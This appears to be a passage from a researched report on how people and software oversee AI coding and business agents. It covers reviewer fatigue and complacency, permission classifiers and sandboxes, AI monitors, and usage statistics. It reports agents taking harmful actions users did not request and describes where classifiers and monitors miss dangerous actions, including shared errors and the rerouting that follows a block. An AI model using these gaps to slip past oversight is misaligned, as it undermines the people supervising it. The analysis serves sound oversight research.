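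People's confidence did not indicate whether they had caught the defect. In 34 of the 43 attempts that missed it, the person rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time was a better indicator, since people spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. But some of the extra time went on fixing the defect after they had found it, so the difference doesn't show how much longer reviews would improve detection.

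Detection rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, although the share of attempts with extra checking stayed at about 92%. More of the checks addressed the specific requirements of the task, and people interpreted the results better. Seeing how their first three programs performed before the second round began may have helped, but every participant saw this feedback, so the study can't separate the effect of feedback from that of practice.

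The 39% detection rate could be lower or higher than what a working team would achieve. The tasks were low-stakes, and several people admitted to putting in less effort for that reason. But the agent made a mistake in two out of three tasks, which gave people far more reason to be suspicious than a good agent would.

### Attention during a long watch

Reviewers may also miss more as a session goes on. Norman Mackworth began the experimental study of this problem during the Second World War, after British radar operators on long patrols failed to notice German submarines. In his test, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, people watched a pointer that moved one step around a circle every second, and reported when it skipped a step. It skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, or on 1% of its movements.

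*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter published by the US National Academies, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour of a two-hour watch and then more slowly. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Many later experiments found the same pattern, typically with at least half of the eventual loss in the first 15 minutes.

Psychologists still disagree about what causes this decline. A watcher may lose the ability to tell a real signal from a normal event, or may become more reluctant to report a doubtful one. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of research on the question. Reviews in the 1970s mostly blamed reluctance. A 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies then found a loss of ability in the great majority of 138 experimental conditions, with a fairly large average effect size of 0.71. *Understanding vigilance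 and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that newer studies consistently link the decline to reluctance and lapses of attention, but not to a loss of ability. If that is right, a reviewer late in a session could still recognise errors, and might report more of them if raising a doubt took less effort.

These experiments resemble live monitoring more than scheduled review. Someone watching Mackworth's pointer had one chance to see each skip, whereas someone reviewing an agent's work can reread it. A single 10-minute review every 2.3 hours is also too short for much of the decline to set in. But a person supervising 13 such agents would spend 130 of every 139 minutes on reviews, which is close to an unbroken watch.

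Nobody has established how steeply detection would fall in that job. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments in which people monitored 6 to 36 signal sources for several hours. Their performance barely declined, although they missed signals throughout. The chapter also cites an experiment with three displays in which the decline began with the first signal.

### Complacency under steady automation

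A person can also check less because the automation seems to be handling the job. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) measured this effect in 40 people using a flight simulator. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the gauges for malfunctions. The system missed some, and the participants had to catch those.

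Some people used automation that caught a constant share of malfunctions. For others, the share alternated between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the people with the constant share were much worse than the others at noticing when the automation failed.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier report by the same team, describes an experiment of this type in more detail. The researchers tested 24 adults over four half-hour sessions. With alternating automation, people soon caught more than 80% of the malfunctions that the automation missed. With steady automation, their detection rate stayed low. In the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off without warning. People used to steady automation improved, but they still caught fewer malfunctions than the others.

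The steady automation had this effect even when it performed poorly. It caught 14 of every 16 malfunctions for half of the people in the steady group and only 9 of 16 for the other half, yet both halves did about equally badly. Justified trust can't easily explain this, because a system that misses 7 of 16 malfunctions doesn't deserve much trust. The researchers' explanation is that people stop revising their opinion of a system that behaves consistently.

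A supervisor who answers email while an agent works is in a similar position to the people in the simulator, who had two other jobs. In the 1993 paper, when watching the gauges was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not the automation was steady. An operator might therefore gain more from setting aside time for reviews than from asking someone to watch the agent all day. The experiments were small, though, and each malfunction lasted only ten seconds, so people could miss one by briefly looking away, whereas an agent's error usually stays in the record.

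Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users, whose answers suggest that something similar happens with agents. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." But users also described deliberately checking less when the stakes were low, which may be a sensible use of their time.

### When errors become rare

A better agent makes fewer errors, so a reviewer who stays just as alert needs more checks to catch each one. If 1 check in 20 contains an error and the reviewer catches 80% of errors, they catch one every 25 checks on average. If the agent improves tenfold, to 1 error in 200 checks, they catch one every 250.

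The detection rate may fall as well. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people detect signals less accurately and more slowly when signals are rare. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which people saw a row of six disks every two seconds and had to report when one was slightly larger. The larger disk appeared in anywhere from 2% to 36% of rows. When it was more common, people reported it correctly more often, but they also raised more false alarms. Rarity therefore lowers detection partly by making people less willing to report a problem.

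Parasuraman and colleagues' results do not fit this neatly, since people who had to catch 7 malfunctions every ten minutes did no better than those who had to catch 2. Both rates are far higher than a reviewer of a good agent would see. It is not yet known whether detection in agent review falls further when only one check in several hundred contains an error.

The table shows what happens if a reviewer's detection rate drops from 80% to 50%. In the middle column, the agent is the same but the reviewer has become complacent. In the last column, the agent has also improved tenfold.

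| | Original agent, alert reviewer | Same agent, complacent reviewer | Better agent, complacent reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks that contain an error | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 200 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Checks per caught error | 25 | 40 | 400 |
| Reviewer time per caught error, at 10 minutes a check | 4.2 hours | 6.7 hours | 67 hours |
| Errors that get through per 1,000 checks | 10 | 25 | 2.5 |

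With the better agent, the reviewer needs 16 times as many checks to catch an error as at the start, but only a quarter as many errors get through. Even with no review, 5 errors per 1,000 checks would get through with the better agent, half as many as with the original agent and an alert reviewer. The work is safer than before, although the reviewer's complacency cancels part of the improvement.

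The middle column is more worrying for someone who leaves the same agent running for months. The agent and the recorded hours of review are the same, but two and a half times as many errors get through.

Whether the better agent still needs a reviewer depends on how much harm an error does. Spending 67 hours to catch one error makes little sense if the error takes ten hours to fix, but it may be worthwhile if the error could empty a bank account. It also depends on how many errors the operator will tolerate. If the limit is 2 uncaught errors per 1,000 checks, the original agent's reviewer would have to catch 96% of errors, but the better agent's reviewer only 60%. The complacent reviewer catches too few errors even for the better agent.

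### Approval prompts and tired reviewers

Some agents ask for permission before each risky action, so a person makes many small decisions instead of doing occasional long reviews. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks by default before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests and introduces software that makes many of the decisions for them. Anthropic warns that answering so many requests leads to approval fatigue.

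The 93% acceptance rate does not measure fatigue, because a careful user would also accept 93% of requests if 93% of them were fine. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous, and the user refuses 70. Those refusals could include all 10 dangerous requests or none, so the detection rate could be anywhere from zero to 100%. Counts of how often experienced users interrupt their agents are ambiguous in the same way. Measuring the detection rate requires knowing which requests the user should have refused.

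If approvals do tire people, an operator could make a system less safe by asking for more of them. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as installing a package or deleting files. An AI model scored each action for risk, and the simulation sent every action above a chosen score to a human reviewer. The simulated reviewer is perfect for the first C actions. After that, the reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action falls by 2 percentage points with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%:

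reliability after ℓ reviews = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Dangerous actions go ahead unchecked when the reviewer sees too few actions, but a reviewer who sees too many is too tired to catch them.

| Reviews before fatigue begins (C) | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
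| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan says that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and that no real reviewers took part. The safest shares also depend on the unusual mix of actions, because Turan had labelled 83 of the 125 (66%) as needing approval or blocking. An agent doing ordinary work would take a far smaller share of dangerous actions, so an operator who copied the 64% figure would almost certainly send too many actions to the reviewer.

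The model's useful idea is that each extra approval request can make the others less effective. It also suggests dividing the same reviews among more people instead of checking less. With a C of 25, one reviewer who saw all 125 actions would review nearly half of them at the 20% minimum, while five people who each reviewed 25 would catch everything. Real reviewers make mistakes even when they are fresh, so the gain would be smaller in practice.

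### Skills that fade without practice

Fatigue and complacency can wear off after a rest or a surprise, but a loss of skill would last much longer. Part of Bainbridge's irony of automation is that operators who rarely do the work themselves get out of practice.

Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". To judge an agent's decisions, a person needs to know the subject, follow what the agent is doing, and remain sceptical. According to the paper, all three weaken when the agent does most of the work. The person gets less practice, loses track of the agent's plan, and falls back on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passed the tests.

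The paper adds that weak oversight could make later agents harder to oversee. Developers use people's approvals to train and evaluate agents. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training could reward agents for confident, simplified summaries, which are even easier to approve without thinking. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a risk and do not claim to have observed it.

There is little direct evidence that supervising agents reduces skill. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that coding agents let students finish tasks without understanding the code. Sessions of about two hours can show that people learned less from the work, but not that they lost skills they already had. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues felt their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI wrote everything for them.

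In another experiment in their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues tested whether people lose skill at a task while automation does it, and found no loss. Eighteen people did three flight tasks by hand for ten minutes, gave one task to the automation for ten minutes, and then took it back. Over four such cycles, they did no worse after the automated periods, and they performed similarly to six people who had no automation. The researchers noted that longer periods of automation might have a different effect. A persistent agent might handle a company's invoices for months, far longer than the ten minutes tested here.

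Skill matters for catching errors. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. If an advanced programmer's skills faded to an intermediate level, they might catch about a third fewer defects. This estimate is rough because it compares different people, and the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

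Critics object that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that authorising a series of actions in real time is harder than judging a web page, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The coding study gives each side some support. Detection nearly doubled between rounds, which suggests that people can learn to check better within one session. But participants who regularly used agents were no better at finding defects than those who didn't, so experience alone may teach little about checking. Participants saw their results in the study, whereas regular users of agents rarely learn which of their approvals were mistakes.

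Mitchell and colleagues also argue that better alignment won't soon make human oversight unnecessary, because flexible agents will always fail in some situations. That may be true, but total risk won't necessarily rise. In the table above, a tenfold improvement in the agent more than made up for the reviewer's complacency. Their argument is strongest for rare errors with very serious consequences, and for agents that run for a long time without improving.

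### Ways to raise the detection rate

Mitchell and colleagues list more than a dozen remedies but give no figures for how well they work on people who supervise agents. Older experiments and the coding study provide some evidence for several of the remedies.

Breaks are the best-supported way to reduce the decline in performance. In Mackworth's experiments, people who rested for 30 minutes after a half-hour watch recovered fully. Klein and Feltmate describe another experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. Asking people to concentrate harder is less reliable. Klein and Feltmate report that urging Mackworth's volunteers to do so had no effect. An encouraging phone call did improve the volunteers' performance, but Klein and Feltmate treat the call as a useful interruption.

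Rotation could mean handing the work to a fresh person or moving the same person to a different task, and the two may not work equally well. *Rest is best* (Helton and Russell, 2015) compared complete rest with interruptions spent on another task and found that rest worked best. A reviewer who switches from one agent's activity log to another's may therefore recover very little.

Planted errors are deliberate mistakes that an operator adds to the agent's work to see whether the reviewer finds them. They are most clearly useful for measuring how many errors a reviewer catches, because the operator knows how many were planted. If a reviewer catches 40 of 50, the estimated detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 89%. The estimate applies only to errors like the planted ones, since a reviewer who catches every wrong bank account number might still not think to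 test a refund.

Planting errors might also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare. If 1 check in 200 contains a real error, an operator could plant nine more errors in every 200 checks to bring the rate back to about 1 in 20. If the detection rate then recovered from 50% to 80%, the number of real errors missed would fall from 2.5 to 1 per 1,000 checks. Someone would have to create the planted errors, though, and make sure that none of them reached a customer.

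Laboratory evidence for this is encouraging. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several studies in which people who trained with frequent signals did better in later sessions than people who trained with rare ones, even when signals in the later sessions were rare. The coding study suggests the benefit may not last. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 attempts came from six people, and across all the tasks, people who had already seen a visible failure did no better than those who had not.

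There is only indirect evidence that reviewers catch more failures when they have fewer items and more time for each. In the simulator experiments, people caught more failures when they had no other work to do, and Turan built the advantage of a lighter load into the model as an assumption. Dissanayake and colleagues did not vary how much time people had. Their second round suggests that extra time will help most if reviewers know which requirements to test, so an operator could combine a lighter load with feedback on the errors missed in earlier reviews.

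Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular practice without automation to preserve skill, but no one has measured its effect on the oversight of agents. An operator with enough reviewers could test it by having half of them do some of the work by hand each week for six months, then planting the same errors in the work that both groups review.

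## Moving checks from people to software

A long run can produce hundreds of actions for someone to approve, and people check the last ones less carefully than the first. Software applies the same checks throughout a run, so operators have begun to give it some of this work. Software can restrict an agent's actions, approve routine ones, test the agent's results, and select which results a person should read. This saves people time only if they can accept most of the software's decisions without review, because otherwise they have to check the software instead of the agent.

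### Limits on what an agent can do

A limit on permissions needs no human judgement while the agent runs. Suppose the supplier-email agent can pay only bank accounts that a person has approved, up to a daily maximum. The person has to check each new account, but that work depends on how often suppliers join or change banks, not on how many hours the agent runs. The daily maximum also limits the harm from an unnoticed error. By the square-root rule, cutting the harm per hour to a quarter doubles the best gap between reviews. Neither limit would stop the agent from paying an approved supplier twice.

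Coding agents often work inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks a command can reach. According to the *Run Modes* documentation for Cursor, a popular coding tool, sandboxed commands can change project files but can't write outside approved locations or contact arbitrary websites. Cursor's cloud agents each have their own machine and never ask for approval.

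Setting up these limits takes human work too. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. If an agent does the same job for a year, that work is spread over many hours of operation, but if its job keeps growing, someone has to keep updating the sandbox.

### Automatic approval in Claude Code and Cursor

Some useful actions fall outside any sandbox, and both Claude Code and Cursor now let software approve most of them. Cursor made its version, Auto-review, the recommended default in May 2026. Anthropic began making auto mode the default in Claude Code in August. Both products use an AI model, called a classifier, to decide whether to allow an action.

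| | Claude Code's auto mode | Cursor's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without the classifier | Reading files, most edits inside the project, actions the user's rules allow | Actions on the user's approved list, commands that can run in the sandbox |
| Goes to the classifier | Most other actions, such as shell commands and network requests | Commands that can't run in the sandbox, other tool calls, web requests |
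| After a block | The agent receives a reason and looks for another way | The agent receives an explanation and looks for another way |
| Reaches a person | After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total, or when the user's rules require approval | When the agent still wants to go ahead after a block, or when a separate protection applies |

Anthropic's *Permission modes* lists what the classifier blocks by default, including production releases, mass deletion of cloud data, and sending sensitive data to outside services. The defaults let an agent install software that the project already lists and save changes to the project's own code repository. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. Cursor's classifier can open files, such as a script the agent is about to run. OpenAI calls a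 similar feature in its coding agent, Codex, "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because it judges only requests that would otherwise wait for a person.

The published error rates come from the companies that sell these products. In Anthropic's tests of an earlier version of auto mode, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. It let through 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With only 52 actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

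In Cursor's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak report that the classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. These figures show that Auto-review rarely interrupts people, but they don't measure how many dangerous actions it lets through. Cursor warns that Auto-review "is not a security boundary".

A per-chat figure also understates how often a long run will need a person. If a typical chat has a 7% chance of an interruption, a run ten times as long has about a 52% chance at the same rate per action. The human time needed per hour is the same, but the operator can no longer assume the run can be left unattended. In Claude Code, if 0.4% of harmless actions were still blocked, those blocks alone would reach the 20-block limit about once every 5,000 actions.

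Auto mode can also lose track of a user's instructions in long sessions. If a user tells the agent not to release anything until they have looked at it, the classifier enforces that instruction by rereading the conversation before each decision. But Claude Code shortens the history of a long session to make room, which can remove the instruction. Anthropic recommends a written rule for anything that must always hold.

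#### How the classifier compares with people

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, each tester received a permission request for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. People caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

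The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than a developer whose own database was at risk. Real users may be more careful, but even if a developer caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers, the classifier would still catch twice as many as the developer. Its advantage also grows with the number of requests, so software is well suited to routine approvals in long runs.

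Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences between the users or their tasks may explain part of the gap. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

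### Tests of the finished work

Software can also check results instead of actions. Every night, a script could compare the supplier-email agent's payments with the company's invoices and report any that don't match. This takes no human time when the records agree. But a payment to a fraudster would pass if its amount matched a genuine invoice, unless someone had programmed the script to check the account number too.

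Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, deliberately created errors that ordinary tests miss. They made 500 changes to the documented behaviour of software in 100 coding tasks, and kept only changes that passed the existing tests. They then wrote a new test for each change, and every test caught the change it targeted. The experiment doesn't show how often agents make such errors.

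When software does the checking, people's work shifts to deciding what to test. An operator can reuse a good set of tests for as long as the requirements stay the same, so the human work per hour of running time falls the longer the agent runs. If the agent writes the tests itself, they may repeat any misunderstanding in its work.

Wang and colleagues concluded that three controls could have addressed most of the errors in their 95 failed runs: an independent judge that reads evidence the agent ignored, success conditions fixed before the run, and rechecks of the agent's beliefs against the outside world. They inferred this from records of the runs and did not test the controls.

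### Choosing what a person should read

If people can't read everything, software can pick out the work most likely to contain a mistake. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measured how much human review this would save in a clinical audit. Sixteen AI systems each answered 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system also stated how confident it was. Answers below a confidence threshold would go to a clinician, and the rest would go through unread. The overall reliability is then

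reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × accuracy of review

The researchers chose each system's threshold using half the questions and tested it on the other half. A system qualified if they could be 95% confident that its overall reliability was at least 76%. Two systems with almost the same accuracy needed very different amounts of review.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
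|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Accuracy on the half of answers it was most confident about | 79.2% | 83.7% |
| Share of answers a clinician must review | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Lowest reviewer accuracy that still meets the target | 80.5% | 67.7% |

GPT-5.4 needed a third more review because its confidence was a poorer guide to whether it was right. Across the 16 systems, accuracy was almost unrelated to how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. An operator who chooses an agent by accuracy alone could therefore end up with much more human review than necessary.

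The amount of review also depends on how finely a system grades its confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence values, and it met the target only when a clinician reviewed every answer. Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen ranked its answers better. But clinicians had to review 61.9% of Qwen's answers, compared with 33.9% of MiniMax's, because Qwen's nearest usable threshold sent them far more answers than the target required.

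No clinicians took part in the study. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, even on the answers the systems were least sure of, which may be the hardest. If real reviewers were right 75% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 would still qualify but GPT-5.4 would not. With a stricter target of 85%, every system needed a person to review more than 90% of its answers, which removes most of the saving.

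#### Finding decisions that users never saw

Picking out the important part of a long run is harder, because the agent may not realise it made a questionable choice. Sun and colleagues built AgentMonBench, released in October 2026, to test whether AI monitors can find such choices. One part uses 100 real coding sessions in which the user objected to something the agent had done. The monitor read everything up to the objection, then had to name the decision the user most needed to confirm and cite the evidence for it.

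The best of the eight models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 61% of sessions. The models were told that every session contained a decision worth raising, so this was easier than real monitoring. For three models working from the raw record, the average fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest third. The researchers' own tool, which groups related actions and evidence, raised the figure for the longest sessions to 53%. When three of the models failed even with this tool, the text they had received always contained the evidence they needed.

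In a separate test, three monitors also had to decide whether a session needed the user's attention at all. The first two columns below give their results with the researchers' tool. The other two show what would happen if 10 of every 100 sessions contained a decision the user should see.

| Monitor | Flagged when it should | Flagged when it shouldn't | Sessions a person reads, of 100 | Important decisions among them, of 10 |
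|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94% | 84% | 85 | 9.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 30% | 33 | 5.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 16% | 20 | 5.4 |

GPT-5.6 Luna saves almost no reading. GLM-5.3 cuts reading by 80% and does much better than choosing 20 sessions at random, which would find two of the ten decisions, but it still misses nearly half of them. These monitors can help a person decide what to read first, but an operator who cares about every such decision can't yet skip the other 80 sessions.

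### Auditing the checker

Suppose a classifier checks 1,000 of an agent's actions, 10 of which are dangerous. The classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions and blocks 0.4% of harmless ones, as in Anthropic's tests. On average, it blocks 8.3 dangerous actions and 4 harmless ones. It allows the other 988, of which 1.7 are dangerous.

A person then reads the 12 blocked actions and a random sample of 100 that the classifier allowed. At 30 seconds each, this takes 56 minutes, compared with more than eight hours to read all 1,000. But the sample will contain 0.17 dangerous actions on average, so it will usually contain none.

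The sample is mainly meant to estimate how much the classifier misses, and 100 actions are too few even for that. If a random sample of n actions contains no errors, the operator can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n. A clean sample of 100 therefore rules out only rates above about 3%, or about 30 dangerous actions in the 988.

The audit becomes more useful the longer the agent runs. If the agent takes 1,000 actions a day and a person reads 100 of them, the sample reaches 1,500 actions after 15 days. It would contain two or three dangerous actions on average, enough to show that the true rate is probably below about 5 in 1,000. The reading takes 12.5 hours, or about two minutes a day if the operator spreads it over a year. The estimate stays valid only while the agent, the classifier and the work stay the same.

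#### When the agent and the checker make the same mistake

The classifier saves much less work if it shares the agent's misunderstandings. Suppose 4 of the 10 dangerous actions come from a misreading of the user's instructions that the classifier shares. It allows all four and misses 17% of the other six. The operator tolerates at most two uncaught dangerous actions per 1,000, so a person has to read enough of the allowed actions to catch those above that limit.

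| | No shared errors | 4 of 10 errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions blocked | 8.3 | 5.0 |
| Dangerous actions allowed | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| Actions a person must read to meet the limit | 12 | about 600 |
| Human time, without the audit sample | 6 minutes | about 5 hours |

Shared errors cancel most of the saving, even if the person spots every dangerous action they read. The classifier may still be better than having a person approve or reject every action. If that person caught 13.6% of the dangerous ones, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, they would let 8.6 of every 10 through. If an action can't be undone, the person would also have to read it before it runs.

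No one knows how often agents and their checkers make the same errors in practice, but auto mode gives some reason for concern. Its default classifier is itself a Claude model. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. The agent may well have made the same mistake. A checker from a different developer might share fewer errors with the agent. An operator can test this by planting both obviously dangerous actions and actions that follow from a plausible misreading of the instructions.

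### Relaxing approval as a record builds up

Many developers and safety researchers favour requiring frequent approvals at first, then relaxing them for work the agent has shown it can do reliably. This is more sensible than a fixed level of supervision, because an operator has much better evidence about an agent after it has made 1,000 payments than after ten.

The strength of that evidence depends on how well people were checking. If the supplier-email agent makes 300 payments and a reviewer who catches every error finds none, the operator can be 95% confident that the agent's error rate is below 1%. If the reviewer catches only 13.6% of errors and finds none, the operator can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 7%.

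The main objection is that an agent's past performance may not predict how it handles new situations. Three hundred correct payments to familiar suppliers are weak evidence of how the agent will handle a foreign supplier, a new kind of fraud or a payment a hundred times larger. Chatrath and colleagues therefore tie each result to a particular agent, set of tools and range of cases, and require a new test when any of these changes substantially. This rule is difficult to apply to persistent agents because every new memory changes the agent slightly. Nobody has established how much memory an agent can add before its past results no longer predict its performance well.

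The operator can limit this risk by relaxing approval for one type of action at a time. The supplier-email agent might pay known suppliers without approval up to the amounts in its record, while a person still approves new accounts and larger payments. After a model update, the operator could bring back approval for the next 300 payments. At one minute each, these approvals would take five hours per update, or 20 hours a year with four updates, no matter how long the agent has been running.

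## Reading the records of deployed agents

Companies have published a lot of data on how people supervise agents in ordinary use. Estimating how much oversight agents need would also require a count of the errors nobody caught, which the companies rarely have.

The drop in interventions by Anthropic's staff shows why that count matters. Between August and December 2025, the average fell from 5.4 to 3.3 interventions per Claude Code session. The table shows two possible explanations for the drop, assuming that each intervention corrects one mistake and that people caught 80% of mistakes in August.

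| | Mistakes per session | Share that people catch | Interventions | Mistakes that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | 6.8 | 80% | 5.4 | 1.4 |
| December, if the agent improved | 4.1 | 80% | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| December, if people became less watchful | 6.8 | 49% | 3.3 | 3.5 |

Claude Code's success rate doubled in the same months, which favours the first explanation, but that rate covers only the staff's hardest tasks, while the intervention figure is an average over all sessions. Claude also judged which tasks were hard and which had succeeded. Interventions were counted per session, so if sessions had become 39% shorter, staff would have intervened just as often per hour as before.

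### Longer turns in Claude Code

Anthropic published these figures in February 2026, together with data on its customers. Much of the data concerns turns, which start when Claude begins to work and end when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

| Measure | Change or difference | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Longest turns (top 0.1%) | under 25 minutes to over 45 | Late September 2025 to early January 2026 |
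| Median turn | about 45 seconds throughout | Same period |
| Sessions with full auto-approval | about 20% to over 40% | Users with under 50 sessions and with 750 |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% to about 9% | Users with about 10 sessions and more experienced users |
| Actions with some human involvement | 87% and 67% | Simple tasks and complex tasks |

The longest turns grew steadily and did not jump when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. The turns may have grown longer because users came to trust the agent, or because they gave it bigger jobs.

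Turn length also depends on how fast the model works. Anthropic sells a faster mode of one model that produces text 2.5 times as quickly. A 40-minute turn spent entirely on producing text would take 16 minutes in that mode, although the user would be trusting the agent with the same work. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, so newcomers with smaller tasks may have caused the drop even if existing users didn't change their habits.

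None of this shows how much supervision the agent received. One user might watch the whole of a 45-minute turn, while another might leave the agent unattended.

### Approvals, interruptions and questions

Experienced users approve fewer actions one by one but interrupt more often. Anthropic attributes this to users letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals, because a user who has turned approvals off can no longer refuse a bad action and has to interrupt instead. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

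Many interruptions are not responses to mistakes. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to continue alone. If the 32% share holds for experienced users, they interrupt to correct or inform the agent in about 3 of every 100 turns.

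A user who interrupts a higher share of turns can also interrupt less often per hour, if the turns are longer. Suppose a new user's turns last one minute and an experienced user's last three. The new user, who interrupts 5% of turns, interrupts three times per hour of agent work. The experienced user, who interrupts 9% of turns, interrupts 1.8 times per hour.

Claude Code also stops to ask questions, more often than users interrupt it. On the most complex tasks, it asks more than twice as often as on the simplest. This could reduce the need for someone to watch, if the agent stops when it is likely to go wrong. But Anthropic warns that it may ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moments. The most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), and 12% of stops were requests for passwords or other access, which an operator could often arrange in advance.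 Answering questions takes time, so an agent that asks more may need less watching but take up just as much of people's time.

The figures of 87% and 67% come from customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models. A person was involved in a smaller share of actions on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler, than on simple ones, such as editing a line of code. Approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds, so people may give less supervision where the agent needs more. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that complex tasks need less oversight. Anthropic also can't see what its customers do with an agent's work afterwards. If a team lets an agent write code alone and then spends a day reviewing it, the agent's actions could all count as having no human involvement. The figures could also overstate human involvement, because Claude classified the actions and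 sometimes reported a person's involvement where there was none.

### Six agent-hours for every employee-hour

Anthropic has since released two more studies. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise*, published in June 2026, covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A typical session had about four turns, and each instruction from the user led to about ten actions, or 16 when Claude made most of the decisions about what to do. The study leaves out agents that run without a user present, which account for a substantial share of all use and probably many of the longest runs.

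By August 2026, agents that Anthropic employees had started themselves were working six hours for every hour that employees worked, according to the October study, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). That ratio excludes fully autonomous agents, as the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 noted in *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*. In the research organisation, the ratio was 19 to 1, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study.

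These ratios limit how much oversight people can give. An employee with six agent-hours to supervise for each hour of their own could spend at most 10 minutes on each agent-hour, even if they did nothing else. At 19 to 1, the maximum is about 3 minutes. According to the Korean summary, the share of work spent managing agents, or "meta-work", also rose from 10% to 22%. If all meta-work were supervision, each agent-hour would get 2.2 minutes at the August ratio. The true figure could be lower, because meta-work includes building monitoring tools, or higher, because people also check agents' work during their ordinary jobs.

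Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Employees therefore almost certainly leave some of it unread. According to the Korean summary, people deleted or reversed code written by agents no more often than code written by people. This may be because agents' code is as good as their colleagues', or because people examine it less closely and so notice fewer of the faults that would lead them to reverse it.

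Agents also spend a lot of time waiting for people. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that waiting for human input causes 80% of session delays. The Korean summary instead reports that waiting takes up about 80% of all session time, which fits better with the statement in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) that the agents wait for people longer than they work. If the summary is right, a five-hour session contains about one hour of work. A user who spends 10 minutes on that session provides 2 minutes of oversight per session hour, or 10 minutes per working hour.

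### OpenAI's interventions on long tasks

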